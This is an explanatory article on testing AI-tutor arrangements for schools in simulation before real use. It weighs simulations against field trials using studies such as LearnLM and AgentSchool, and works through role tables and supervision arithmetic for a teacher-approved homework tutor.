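# Testing human-AI arrangements for schools in simulation before real use

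## What it means to rehearse a school in simulation

A human-AI arrangement in a school is a stated division of tasks, permissions, information and responsibility among AI agents, the professionals who work with them and the people who supervise both. An AI agent here is an AI system that takes actions towards a task, such as answering a pupil's question. For example, a secondary school might offer evening help with mathematics homework. An AI tutor would draft each message to a pupil, a teacher would approve it before the pupil saw it, and a school leader would audit a sample of the approvals each week. Mistakes in such a scheme affect children, so researchers propose rehearsing it first in a simulated school, a computer model in which artificial pupils, teachers and managers stand in for real ones.

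Part of the example has already been tried. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a UK trial with 165 secondary pupils in which 17 expert tutors read every message drafted by an AI tutor, LearnLM, and approved, edited or replaced it. The trial therefore measured LearnLM together with 17 attentive experts. A school that used the same software with one tired teacher would be running a different arrangement.

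For the same reason, a rehearsal has to cover the whole arrangement. A teacher with thirty drafts waiting may approve them unread. A leader who audits only approvals never sees the good drafts the teacher threw away, or the pupils who logged off before an answer came. Even a hard test of the tutor alone would miss these faults, because they lie outside the tutor.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives experimental evidence that the surrounding rules matter. In its artificial market, four buyers and four sellers traded under five sets of rules. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to interpret and produce language, made all the decisions. The traders' private values and costs stayed the same, so the best possible result was always three trades per period with a joint gain of 120. In a call market, where everyone submits a sealed price and a central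 rule matches them, the traders realised 88.6% of that gain. When they had to bargain in random pairs, they realised 56.4%. Prices in the bargained deals were close to the competitive level, so looking only at those prices would hide the loss, which came from deals that were never made. A school could be misled in the same way if it judged the homework scheme only by the messages that pupils received, because it would overlook any that failed to arrive.

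The ranking of the models also changed with the rules. Gemini captured the entire gain in the call market, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 35.2% in a continuous auction, where GPT-5 captured 89.1%. The experiment is small, with eight traders, five periods and no humans, and its percentages don't apply to schools. It is still a good reason to distrust any test that varies the AI but not the rules.

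### From hand-written rules to language models

Simulated schools rely on agent-based modeling, a technique older than LLMs in which overall outcomes arise from many individuals who follow rules and interact. *AgentSchool* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into five parts: the individuals, their environment, a map of who interacts with whom, the rules each individual follows, and the outputs the researcher observes.

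In the homework example, the individuals are the tutor, the pupils, the teacher and the school leader. The tutor can be the actual software the school plans to buy, while the others are simulated people. The environment includes the chat system and the timetable, and the map might let pupils reach the teacher only through the tutor. The rules include how fast the teacher reads, and the outputs include waiting times and the number of wrong messages that get through. The outputs come from running the simulation, not from the modeller. For example, a backlog might appear every Sunday evening because many pupils put off their homework and one teacher reads at a limited speed.

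For decades modellers wrote the rules by hand, typically as if-then statements. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one of the most influential results from these models was that cooperation and norms can emerge among self-interested individuals. But the simulated individuals exchanged abstract information and had no background knowledge of the world. A rule-based pupil could have a number representing its understanding of fractions, but it could not send the tutor a muddled question about them.

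Work on simulated pupils ran into a similar limit. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) traces that history from the rule-based tutoring systems of the 1980s and 1990s. The most ambitious of these compared each step of a pupil's solution with an ideal one, so designers had to catalogue every possible error in advance. Later systems used a pupil's answers to estimate how likely the pupil was to have mastered a skill. They were cheaper to build but covered narrow aspects of learning. Simulations often went untested even before LLMs. The paper cites an earlier review of studies from 2010 to 2019, in which almost half of the simulated-learner studies had no formal validation, meaning no test of the simulation against independent evidence.

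With an LLM, the designer no longer has to write a rule for every situation. As *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) explains, the designer describes a role, a personality, motives and memories in ordinary language, and the model produces behaviour that fits the circumstances. The best-known early example is Smallville, a virtual town from 2023 inhabited by 25 LLM-driven characters.

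LLMs make simulated characters more flexible, but Ye and colleagues warn that these characters can drift out of their role, invent memories that contradict one another, react to small changes in the prompt's wording, or sound plausible without a coherent underlying state. As a compromise, their program stores what each pupil knows, remembers and misunderstands as explicit variables, and the LLM turns that state into speech and action. In each cycle, the program works out what every individual can observe, the LLM produces an action, and the program checks the action and updates the stored state. It then logs both the visible event and the hidden change, so a researcher can later see why a simulated pupil answered differently on Thursday than on Monday.

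### Three things called a sandbox

Ye and colleagues call LLM-based social simulations "sandboxes", but people who work on AI in schools also encounter the word in two other senses. A supplier who reports a successful sandbox test could mean any of the three.

In computing, the glossary entry *Sandbox* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a sandbox as a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources it isn't authorised to use. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), applies this idea to AI agents. When a model under test asks to run code, the code runs inside the sandbox, while the software that issues the commands stays outside. Testers can limit the model's tools and its access to the host machine and the network. For the homework tutor, a sandbox would keep a test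 run from touching the school's real pupil records, but it wouldn't need to include any simulated pupils.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme for supervised trials. *Chapter VI* of the EU AI Act defines it as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" and requires each member state to ensure that its authorities establish at least one. In a sandbox, providers can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision, where appropriate in real-world conditions. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016 and reports that Spain's AI sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 statement by the Council of the EU, the deadline for national sandboxes has been postponed by a year, to 2 August 2027.

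SLATE, a research centre at the University of Bergen, took part in the Norwegian data protection authority's AI sandbox with a learning-analytics project that also involved Oslo's education agency (SLATE, 2021). The participants planned to work on the legal basis for using personal data, how to use no more of it than necessary, and what to tell the people affected. A simulated school would not have settled those questions. The homework scheme could in principle go through all three kinds of sandbox. The tutor could run in an isolated environment while it chats with simulated pupils, then enter a supervised legal trial with real pupils.

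### AgentSchool, built and planned

AgentSchool, a proposal Ye and colleagues published in May 2026, states the idea of rehearsal most directly. They present it as a "wind tunnel" for education. Aircraft engineers test a wing in controlled air before anyone flies it, and a school authority could similarly test a way of teaching on simulated pupils before using it with children. The comparison makes the simulator sound more reliable than it has been shown to be. A wind tunnel blows real air over the wing, and engineers have long experience of using its readings to predict flight. Ye and colleagues have not yet adjusted AgentSchool's parameters so that its outputs match long-term classroom data. They recommend it for generating hypotheses, comparing mechanisms and spotting risks, with expert review and field validation before any high-stakes decision.

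Ye and colleagues intend their simulation to be used, among other things, to test different ways of dividing work between people and AI. In their example, an AI system writes diagnostic questions, which reveal what a pupil has misunderstood, and a human teacher chooses the pupil's support, such as a hint or an easier task. A rehearsal could then show whether an AI-written lesson plan still works when pupils' misconceptions differ from the expected ones, or whether the teacher comes to rely too heavily on the automated diagnosis. They describe this as a possibility and do not report running it. Their experiments covered a geography lesson, with various pairings of simulated pupils and teachers, and conversation at recess.

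The recess runs lasted 300 rounds with 11 or 30 simulated pupils, who chose whether to start, join or leave a conversation. Introverted pupils tended to settle at the edge of the group. In a run with two aggressive pupils, the others drew away from them and closer to one another. Ye and colleagues treat these patterns as plausible but make no claim about how common they are in real classrooms.

| | Tried by May 2026 | Planned |
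|---|---|---|
| People | Pupils, teachers | Principals, curriculum coordinators, evaluators, policymakers |
| Settings | A lecture-style lesson, recess | Laboratories, libraries, counselling rooms, offices |
| Pupils' inner state | Knowledge, memory, ways of reasoning, misconceptions | Emotion, motivation, identity, values |
| Time | One lesson, 300 rounds of conversation | Months, years, decades |

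As the table shows, AgentSchool has pupils and a teacher, but the school leader who audits the approvals in the homework scheme is still future work.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle to simulating a whole school. Ye and colleagues approximate it by multiplying the number of active individuals by the number of time steps and by the average computation per individual step. Thirty pupils in a 45-minute lesson, at one step a minute, need 1,350 individual steps. Six hundred pupils over a year of 190 five-hour days would need about 34 million at the same level of detail. AgentSchool reduces the computation by simulating important moments turn by turn and compressing routine periods into summary updates. This works for studying a difficult lesson but less well for the homework scheme, because a teacher who stops reading the drafts does so during the routine periods that are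 compressed.

Two earlier systems also use LLM agents to simulate teaching and school life. Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents*, built SimClass, which puts real users in a class with an LLM teacher and LLM classmates, and tried it in two real courses. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution in Simulation*, built AI-Agent School, in which 10 simulated teachers and 40 simulated pupils, but no managers, spend five days in a school of 25 areas. They evaluated it against reference data written largely by LLMs and then edited by experts.

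SimClass is mainly for teaching people, and Ye and colleagues hold that simulations for teaching and for research need different tests. *A multi-agent AI classroom based on dual-process reasoning hazards* (2026) reports a pilot in which 11 prospective physics teachers practised their questioning on five simulated students. The trainees' diagnostic scores improved after the whole teaching sequence, although in the simulation they kept questioning different students in much the same way. The pilot can succeed as teaching even if the simulated students are crude, as long as the trainees learn something. But a simulation meant to inform a school's decision has to support conclusions about real pupils and staff.

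### Three standards for a simulated school

Ye and colleagues name three targets for validating such a simulation, and complain that researchers often conflate them.

Behavioural believability is about whether the dialogue sounds realistic. If a simulated thirteen-year-old asks the homework tutor "wait, why do you flip the second one", a mathematics teacher would recognise a pupil stuck on dividing fractions. LLMs do this well, and Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues describe their language as highly realistic.

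Educational mechanism fidelity concerns the process that produces the dialogue. For example, a simulated pupil who believes that longer decimals are always larger should rank 0.35 above 0.4, which is wrong, and 0.65 above 0.4, which happens to be right, and should keep applying this rule until the teaching challenges it. A simulated pupil who says "oh, I see" after one hint and then makes random errors may produce equally convincing dialogue, but would be no use for testing whether the tutor's explanations work.

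The third target, institutional counterfactual usefulness, matters most for testing arrangements. A counterfactual is what would have happened under a different choice. The school with the homework scheme might ask what would change if the teacher approved only the drafts that the tutor marks as uncertain. A useful simulation would correctly predict whether the errors reaching pupils and the teacher's evening workload would rise or fall, or it would expose a failure that nobody had thought of. Nobody can tell from reading transcripts whether a simulation does this, and the school has no records to check it against because the new scheme does not exist yet.

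Ye and colleagues argue that a simulator built only to reproduce present-day classrooms can penalise the novelty that reform requires. The argument has force, but it also removes the most obvious check on the simulator, which is whether it reproduces those classrooms. They propose instead to match the simulation to whatever data bear on the particular claim and, where data are missing, to rule out results that contradict educational theory, such as a pupil mastering a topic in one leap. Results checked only against theory can be no more reliable than the theory, and theories of learning are little help in predicting how long a tired teacher will keep reading drafts.

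Meeting one target does not guarantee meeting another. Ye and colleagues point out that a role-play system can produce convincing dialogue and still miss the other two targets. Conversely, a simple rule-based model with no dialogue, only arrival times for messages and a reading speed for the teacher, might predict the Sunday backlog quite well. Ye and colleagues designed AgentSchool for mechanism fidelity and institutional usefulness, but their experiments so far address only mechanism fidelity, and only by comparing one simulated condition with another.

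## Deciding whether to simulate or to run a trial in a real school

A school needs a reason to start with a simulation instead of a small, careful trial on real pupils. Ye and colleagues give three: harm to a child may be impossible to undo, newer AI models come out before a trial ends, and a change in one part of a school affects others. A fourth reason is that an AI tutor can change a teacher's job from writing messages to approving them. All four reasons are partly true, but not all of them favour simulation.

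### Harm that a school may not be able to undo

Ye and colleagues contrast educational AI with recommendation engines, which a company can launch and then judge by what people click. An AI tutor affects pupils who are still forming habits of attention and reasoning, and it may help them get more answers right this month while making them less persistent.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics pupils. Those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A school that looked only at the practice scores would have had reason to expand the tutor's use.

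The result doesn't show that the damage was permanent, and a teacher can go over a topic again with pupils who did badly in one exam. Evidence is missing on whether either harm or gains last. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for AI Hub for Education, found American studies in which learning gains lasted three days to a week, but nothing that settles whether they last longer.

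Even if the damage is permanent, a simulation can reveal it only if the model includes the process that causes it. One plausible explanation for the poor exam results is that pupils let the tutor do their thinking. To reproduce this, simulated pupils would have to think less whenever help is available, and learn less as a result. A modeller who already suspects this problem can build it into the model, but the results will then mostly reflect that assumption. A school is likely to find out more about slow harm to learning from a short pilot that ends with an unaided test.

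Rare and sudden harm needs separate consideration. In the LearnLM trial, expert tutors checked every message from an AI tutor, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful content and only five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. But the tutors who searched for errors afterwards reviewed only the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count would have missed any bad draft that a tutor had approved.

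The trial was also too small for testers to learn much about rare events. Suppose one draft in 10,000 is dangerous, such as a careless reply to a pupil who mentions self-harm. A trial with 3,617 drafts would have only about a 30% chance of containing one. In a simulation, testers can send the tutor a hundred messages that mention self-harm in an afternoon and see what happens to each. They still won't learn how often real pupils write such messages, or whether a real teacher would notice a bad reply at the end of a long day.

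### Whether trials are too slow

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, distinguish two problems. Evaluation lag is the time between a product's arrival and the first credible evidence about it. Intervention drift is the change in the product during that time, as the supplier alters the model, the interface or the safeguards. The LearnLM trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 and used a model built from Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the time the results came out in December, its researchers were advising anyone repeating the work to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

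Harrison and colleagues also show how quick a trial can be. They tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with biology, chemistry and physics pupils aged about 13 to 15 in English secondary schools. Software randomly assigned each pupil either to one Medly activity of about 30 minutes a week for four weeks, or to 30 minutes a week of revision with any other resources. Pupils in the Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the others. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.48.

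Running the trial quickly weakened the evidence. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the last one, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). If the pupils who left were unlike those who stayed, the estimate could be too high or too low. Surveys about how the software was used came back from only six of the 39 teachers' trials, and in four of those six it had been used in lessons although it was meant as homework. All five researchers are affiliated with What Worked Education, whose platform ran the trial, so they have an interest in the method. They call the result preliminary and want other schools to repeat the trial.

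So the complaint that trials are slow is fair for outcomes that take years to appear, but weak for those that appear within a term. A simulation also goes out of date when the supplier changes the tutor's model, just as a trial does, but a school can rerun it overnight with the new version and the same simulated pupils.

Harrison and colleagues point out that interfaces and models may change quickly, while functions such as diagnostic feedback are more stable and the teaching purpose is more stable still. A rule that a teacher must approve every message could also outlast several versions of the AI tutor. A trial of that rule would stay informative as long as new versions produced roughly the same number and kind of drafts needing correction.

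### Effects that spread through a school

Ye and colleagues describe a chain in which a new form of assessment changes teachers' workload, workload changes the quality of feedback, feedback changes motivation, and motivation changes how pupils treat one another. They argue that researchers cannot cleanly isolate these links in a conventional study.

Field studies give some support for parts of the chain. Walker and colleagues cite a study in which giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their pupils' motivation and confidence, even though the pupils did not use it. They also cite a study in which a general teaching chatbot lowered achievement among pupils of weaker teachers.

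But a real school already contains all these links, including the ones no modeller has thought of, so a field trial captures their combined effect without anyone having to describe them. A simulation contains only the links someone has built, though the modeller can change one while holding the others still. If the homework scheme fails in a pilot, the school may not know whether the tutor, the teacher's workload or the pupils' boredom was to blame. In a simulation, it can double the teacher's reading speed and see whether the scheme still fails.

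The trial's design also determines which effects it can measure. When researchers assign pupils within one school to different groups, anything that affects the whole school, such as an exhausted mathematics department, affects both groups and so doesn't show up when they are compared. To measure such effects, researchers have to assign whole schools or departments, which takes many more pupils and much more money. Even within a team of tutors, it can be difficult to keep the groups separate. In the LearnLM trial, the same tutors worked both with and without the AI, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned something about teaching from supervising it. If they used what they learned in their sessions without the AI, the trial underestimated the difference between the two kinds of session.

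### What happens to the teacher's job

The LearnLM tutors took responsibility for every message, including those they had not written. They seem to have liked the work. Their average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5, and one tutor told the researchers they were disappointed when a session had no AI suggestions. But these were experienced teachers who had agreed to join a trial. A teacher who is assigned this duty could feel very differently about answering to a parent for an AI's mistake.

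How carefully supervisors read is also uncertain. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) examined 1,349 pieces of AI-written feedback that teachers could edit before using. The teachers left 77.8% of them unchanged, and 57 of the 117 teachers never edited any. Many drafts may have needed no change, and teachers reviewed an average of only 11.5 each, but teachers who had stopped reading could produce the same results. The LearnLM tutors approved a similar share, 74.4%, without any edit. Because a high approval rate can reflect either good drafts or inattentive supervisors, checking supervisors' attention requires adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the workflow and counting how many get through.

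Ye and colleagues themselves describe teaching as a cultural activity, with beliefs and routines that teachers must unlearn before a new approach takes hold. An LLM playing a teacher can produce a speech about professional identity, but it has no career to protect and no union to consult. Questions about accountability are therefore a reason to rehearse with real staff and agree in writing who is responsible for what, but a weak reason to build simulated teachers.

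### What trials have already tested

In the LearnLM trial, researchers first randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive pre-written hints after a mistake and 74 to receive live tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. After a mistake, pupils tried the same question again and later moved on to a new topic.

| Support after a mistake | Correct on second try | Correct on first question of next topic |
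|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Live tutoring clearly beat hints. It is much less certain that LearnLM beat human tutors on the next topic. The researchers estimated an advantage of 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better. Google and Eedi, which provide the model and the platform, ran the study.

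Tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts after changing at most one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. Of all the edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 19.5% changed the tone. A school that told its supervisors to check only the mathematics would lose most of these edits.

The trial had no group in which LearnLM worked without a supervisor, so it cannot show how much the supervision added. The researchers also could not measure how many pupils one tutor can handle, because tutors moved between the two kinds of session within the same lesson. An informal test afterwards suggested that tutors could keep up more conversations at once with the AI's help. The number of pupils one person can handle is the most important figure for the homework scheme, in which one teacher has thirty drafts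 waiting.

Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a different division of work. A tutor who was stuck could press a button to get three suggested replies from the AI system, then use, edit or ignore them. The system never wrote to pupils. The researchers gave the tool to a random half of the tutors at an online company. The analysis covers 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, mostly from low-income families in a southern US school district, over about seven weeks in 2024.

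Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. For tutors whom the company had rated lowest, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The tool also led tutors to ask pupils more often to explain their reasoning and to give less generic praise. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs $20 per tutor a year to run.

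Many tutors did not press the button. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 points, while having it available raised the rate by 4. Dividing 4 by 14 implies that tutors used it in roughly three sessions out of ten. The researchers had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year mathematics scores. Those scores showed no significant gain, but pupils switched between tutors too often for a fair test.

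Larger trials have since tested AI tutors without a human in each conversation. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, spent two years testing Khanmigo, an AI tutor attached to Khan Academy's exercises, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils with access gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. Almost all (96%) tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A simulation can hide this kind of failure because a simulated pupil usually replies when the program gives it a turn.

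Trials can vary the rules as well as the software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, researchers assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils to practise with or without AI support and, separately, with or without a requirement to master each step before moving on. Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions and answered more of them correctly. A larger British successor to the LearnLM trial will vary the information given to the AI tutor. According to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), one group's tutor will see the pupil's past performance and misconceptions, another group will have human experts, and the main outcome will be a standardised test.

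Universities have gone further with adult students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed whatever AI support they thought would help, and learning improved, as measured by supervised in-person exams. Simmhan and Kulkarni (2025), in *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education*, made an AI agent the main instructor of a course for 17 students in Bangalore. The human lecturer introduced each topic and took questions at the end. Their early report covers how students engaged with the agent but not yet how much they learned.

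Field trials can therefore test arrangements in which an expert approves every message, an AI system advises a tutor, or an AI tutor works with pupils directly. The school trials above did not test a teacher who reads only the drafts marked as uncertain, a queue that grows until the supervisor falls behind, a leader who audits the supervisor, or a night when the supervisor is absent. Researchers could run trials of the first three, but deliberately leaving children unsupervised to see what goes wrong is harder to defend, so simulation has a clear advantage for the fourth.

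### How thin the field evidence is

A school that wants to rely on earlier trials has few to choose from. Walker and colleagues' collection at Stanford held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026. Only 52, about 3%, met their standard for showing cause and effect, up from 20 in the previous review. Forty-two of these tested tools for students and 12 tested tools for educators, with some testing both. Most of the new papers come from universities and colleges. Five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, where the previous review had found none.

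The 12 papers on educators' tools are the most relevant to dividing work between AI and teachers, but their findings conflict. Tutor CoPilot helped weaker tutors most, while the general teaching chatbot harmed the pupils of weaker teachers. Walker and colleagues suggest that the tools may differ in how much expertise a user needs to judge their output.

Results for pupils' own tools vary as much. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes one AI tutor that may have helped struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics and another that hurt college students' engagement and grades. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 1 December 2026) reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. In the LearnLM trial, where humans could rewrite every message, the AI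 sessions did at least as well as the human ones. Susanna Loeb, one of the Stanford reviewers, says in *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that there is still no solid evidence for AI tutoring at scale in the US.

Suppliers rarely provide the missing evidence. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel, 2026) describes a September 2026 brief from EdReports, a non-profit organisation that reviews teaching materials. EdReports examined ten companies and found that only one offered third-party evidence that its AI features improved results. One school principal told Apfel that tools the school was already using turned out to contain AI that nobody had mentioned. A school in that position is using an arrangement it never chose, and it first needs to find out what the software does.

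Thin evidence is a reason to run more trials, but some schools can no longer run them. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced sweeping restrictions for all ages. New York City schools could not try the homework scheme with twelve-year-olds this year. The New York rule appears not to cover a tool such as Tutor CoPilot, which only the tutor sees, or a rehearsal with simulated pupils. The moratorium year could be a good time to run such a rehearsal.

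### Rehearsing with real staff, as hospitals do

Hospitals have a practice that falls between a computer simulation and a trial. Before a new ward or emergency department admits patients, doctors and nurses may rehearse emergencies in the empty building, using their own equipment and a mannequin or an actor as the patient. Observers note hazards, such as an alarm that staff can't hear from the next room or a trolley that won't fit through a door, so that managers can fix them before patients arrive.

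The method works because the uncertain parts are real. A nurse who cannot find a drug cupboard in the rehearsal would probably not have found it on opening day either. In a fully artificial hospital, the simulated nurse finds the cupboard if the program supplies its location. A list of hazards from a rehearsal is useful even to someone who doubts the rest of the exercise, because anyone can check the hazards in the building itself. Hazards found in a simulation with artificial people are hypotheses until staff confirm them.

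For the homework scheme, the equivalent would be real teachers approving the real tutor's drafts on their own laptops on a Sunday evening, with simulated pupils instead of real ones. No child could be harmed, and the school would learn how long the work takes. It would learn less about the effects of boredom, because teachers who know they are in a rehearsal are likely to read more carefully than they would in the sixth week of term.

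### Choosing between a simulation and a pilot

Four things should decide whether to simulate or run a trial in a real school, though no study has tested them as a procedure. One is reversibility, which depends on how bad the harm is and how soon the school would notice it. An unhelpful hint on Monday does little harm if a teacher sees the pupil on Tuesday. Another is rarity. A rare event may not happen during a pilot, but testers can make it happen in a simulation as often as they like, provided they can describe it first.

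A simulation of the approval queue needs realistic figures for when pupils send messages and how fast teachers read, which a school can collect from its existing systems or in a week of observation. A pilot produces its own data but needs a comparison group, or the school won't know what would have happened anyway. The school should also weigh the money and teaching time that either method would take against the ordinary alternative. If practice exercises without AI do as well as those with it, as in Tennessee, a school may have no reason to test the more complicated arrangement.

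When an AI system writes to children, both a simulation and a real trial will often be necessary, because common outcomes have to be studied with real pupils and rare failures are too dangerous to wait for. The simulation should then come first, so that its findings can change the trial.

| Choice | Can the school undo the harm? | How rare is the feared event? | What data are available? | What does it cost? | Example |
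|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate | Not reliably, or local rules forbid a pilot | Too rare for a pilot, but staff can describe it | Message times, staffing, reading speeds | Repeat runs are cheap; a trial large enough to see the event is not | Deciding who responds when a pupil mentions self-harm at 11 p.m. |
| Pilot | Yes, within days | Common enough to count in a few weeks | Little in advance; the pilot supplies it | Low, with a simple comparison group | An AI system that suggests replies to the teacher only |
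| Do both | Mostly, if staff notice early | Some failures are common, others rare and serious | Enough to set the simulated workload, and a test of learning for the pilot | Moderate, with most of it in staff time | A teacher who approves only the drafts marked as uncertain |
| Do neither | No, and nobody knows what the early signs would be | Unknown | None that would make either result believable | More than the likely benefit | An AI system that moves pupils to a lower mathematics class without appeal |

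## Describing the arrangement: roles, permissions and workload

A school running a simulation has to specify exactly what the program should simulate. "A human stays in the loop" is too vague, because it could describe a teacher who reads every draft before a pupil sees it or one who gets a link to the chats once a week. For each role, the description should state the tasks, the information available, the permitted actions, the cases that must be passed to someone else, the time available and who is accountable for mistakes.

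### What to write down for each role

The table describes the homework scheme in this form, with invented details. The safeguarding lead is the member of staff responsible for children's welfare.

| | AI tutor | Teacher | School leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Draft a reply to each pupil's message | Approve, edit or replace every draft | Audit 50 drafts a week |
| Sees | The exercise, the pupil's answer, this evening's chat | The same, plus the pupil's earlier work and the queue | Approved, edited and discarded drafts, waiting times, abandoned chats |
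| May do | Propose a message, but not send it | Send a message, pause the tutor | Change the rules, call in a second teacher, switch the tutor off |
| Must escalate | Any mention of harm, to the teacher at once | A risk to a child, to the safeguarding lead; a queue of more than 20 drafts, to the school leader | A repeated fault, to the supplier |
| Time | 10 seconds a draft | 15 seconds a draft, 7 to 9 p.m. | One hour a week |
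| Who answers for a mistake | The supplier for faults in the software, the leader for choosing it | The teacher, while the queue is within the limit | The leader, including for drafts the teacher approved while the queue was over the limit |

Filling in such a table can expose a fault before any program runs. In this example, the teacher must report a long queue to a leader who spends one hour a week on the scheme and is unlikely to be watching on a Sunday evening. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that software determine, case by case, which person or group has to decide. To use this approach, the school would need a rota naming someone for each evening and a substitute in case of illness.

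The list of permitted actions should be short and fixed. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop whose staff are all LLM agents. Each role is defined by the business data it is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose. Agents choose from a fixed catalogue, because the simulated market cannot process decisions in free text, and a chief executive accepts or rejects each proposal. An agent can set a price, but only the market model calculates how many people buy. A simulated school needs the same restriction, so that a simulated teacher may approve a message but cannot declare that the pupil has understood it.

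Zeng and colleagues also log who proposed each decision and how the chief executive ruled on it, so they can trace a bad result to its source. In the homework scheme, such a log would show whether the teacher had read and approved a wrong draft or never opened it.

In MiniCorp, all roles see the same business data, and the agents decide for themselves when to escalate. A school should decide in advance what each role can see and when the AI should escalate. What the AI tutor sees affects how much work is left for the teacher. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the likely misconception, but nothing about earlier sessions. It could not greet a returning pupil as someone it knew, so the human tutors added such personal touches themselves. A simulation that gave the AI tutor each pupil's full history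 would test a different arrangement from the one in that study.

The description also has to distinguish what each role must do from what it may do. MOISE+, a notation for organisations of software agents, does this by listing the roles and their relations, then the goals, and then which goals each role is obliged or permitted to pursue (*An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, 2010). In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each obligation or permission can also include a time, so a line might read "obligation (teacher, review drafts, 7 to 9 p.m.)". The LearnLM tutors were obliged to read every draft, whereas Tutor CoPilot's users were only permitted to ask for suggestions, and in most sessions they didn't.

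Software also needs a hard limit on its permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fixed ceiling for each role but notes that particular tasks may need much less. The homework tutor's ceiling might allow access to the current pupil's chat but not to any safeguarding files, whatever a pupil asks for.

Schools may be most tempted to leave the responsibility entry blank. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses a matrix that shows who performs each activity, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. In its example, three roles may trigger an emergency stop, but only one is accountable. Similarly, any teacher on duty could pause the homework tutor, and the leader would answer for the decision. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed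 systems. In the table, the leader therefore answers for drafts approved while the queue is over its limit, since teachers can't fairly answer for messages they had no time to read.

### Arithmetic before simulation

The entry for time alone can rule out an arrangement. In an invented session, 120 pupils work for 30 minutes and the AI tutor drafts 10 messages for each, or 1,200 in all. A teacher who spends 15 seconds on each draft can check 120 in the session, so checking every draft would take ten teachers.

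If the school has only one teacher and every draft has to wait for approval, the teacher clears four drafts a minute while 40 arrive. At the end of the 30-minute session, 1,080 are still unread, and clearing them would take another four and a half hours.

The school might instead let the tutor send most messages directly and ask the teacher to check a random tenth. If 1% of the drafts are wrong, that makes 12, and on average 1.2 of them fall in the sample. A teacher who spots 80% of errors catches about one, and the other 11 reach pupils. The chance that the teacher catches none is about 37%.

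| Option | Pupils | Teachers | Wrong drafts | Caught | Reach pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 120 | 10 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Read a random tenth | 120 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Read the tenth that the tutor marks as uncertain, if it includes 9 of the 12 wrong drafts | 120 | 1 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Read everything, for fewer pupils | 12 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

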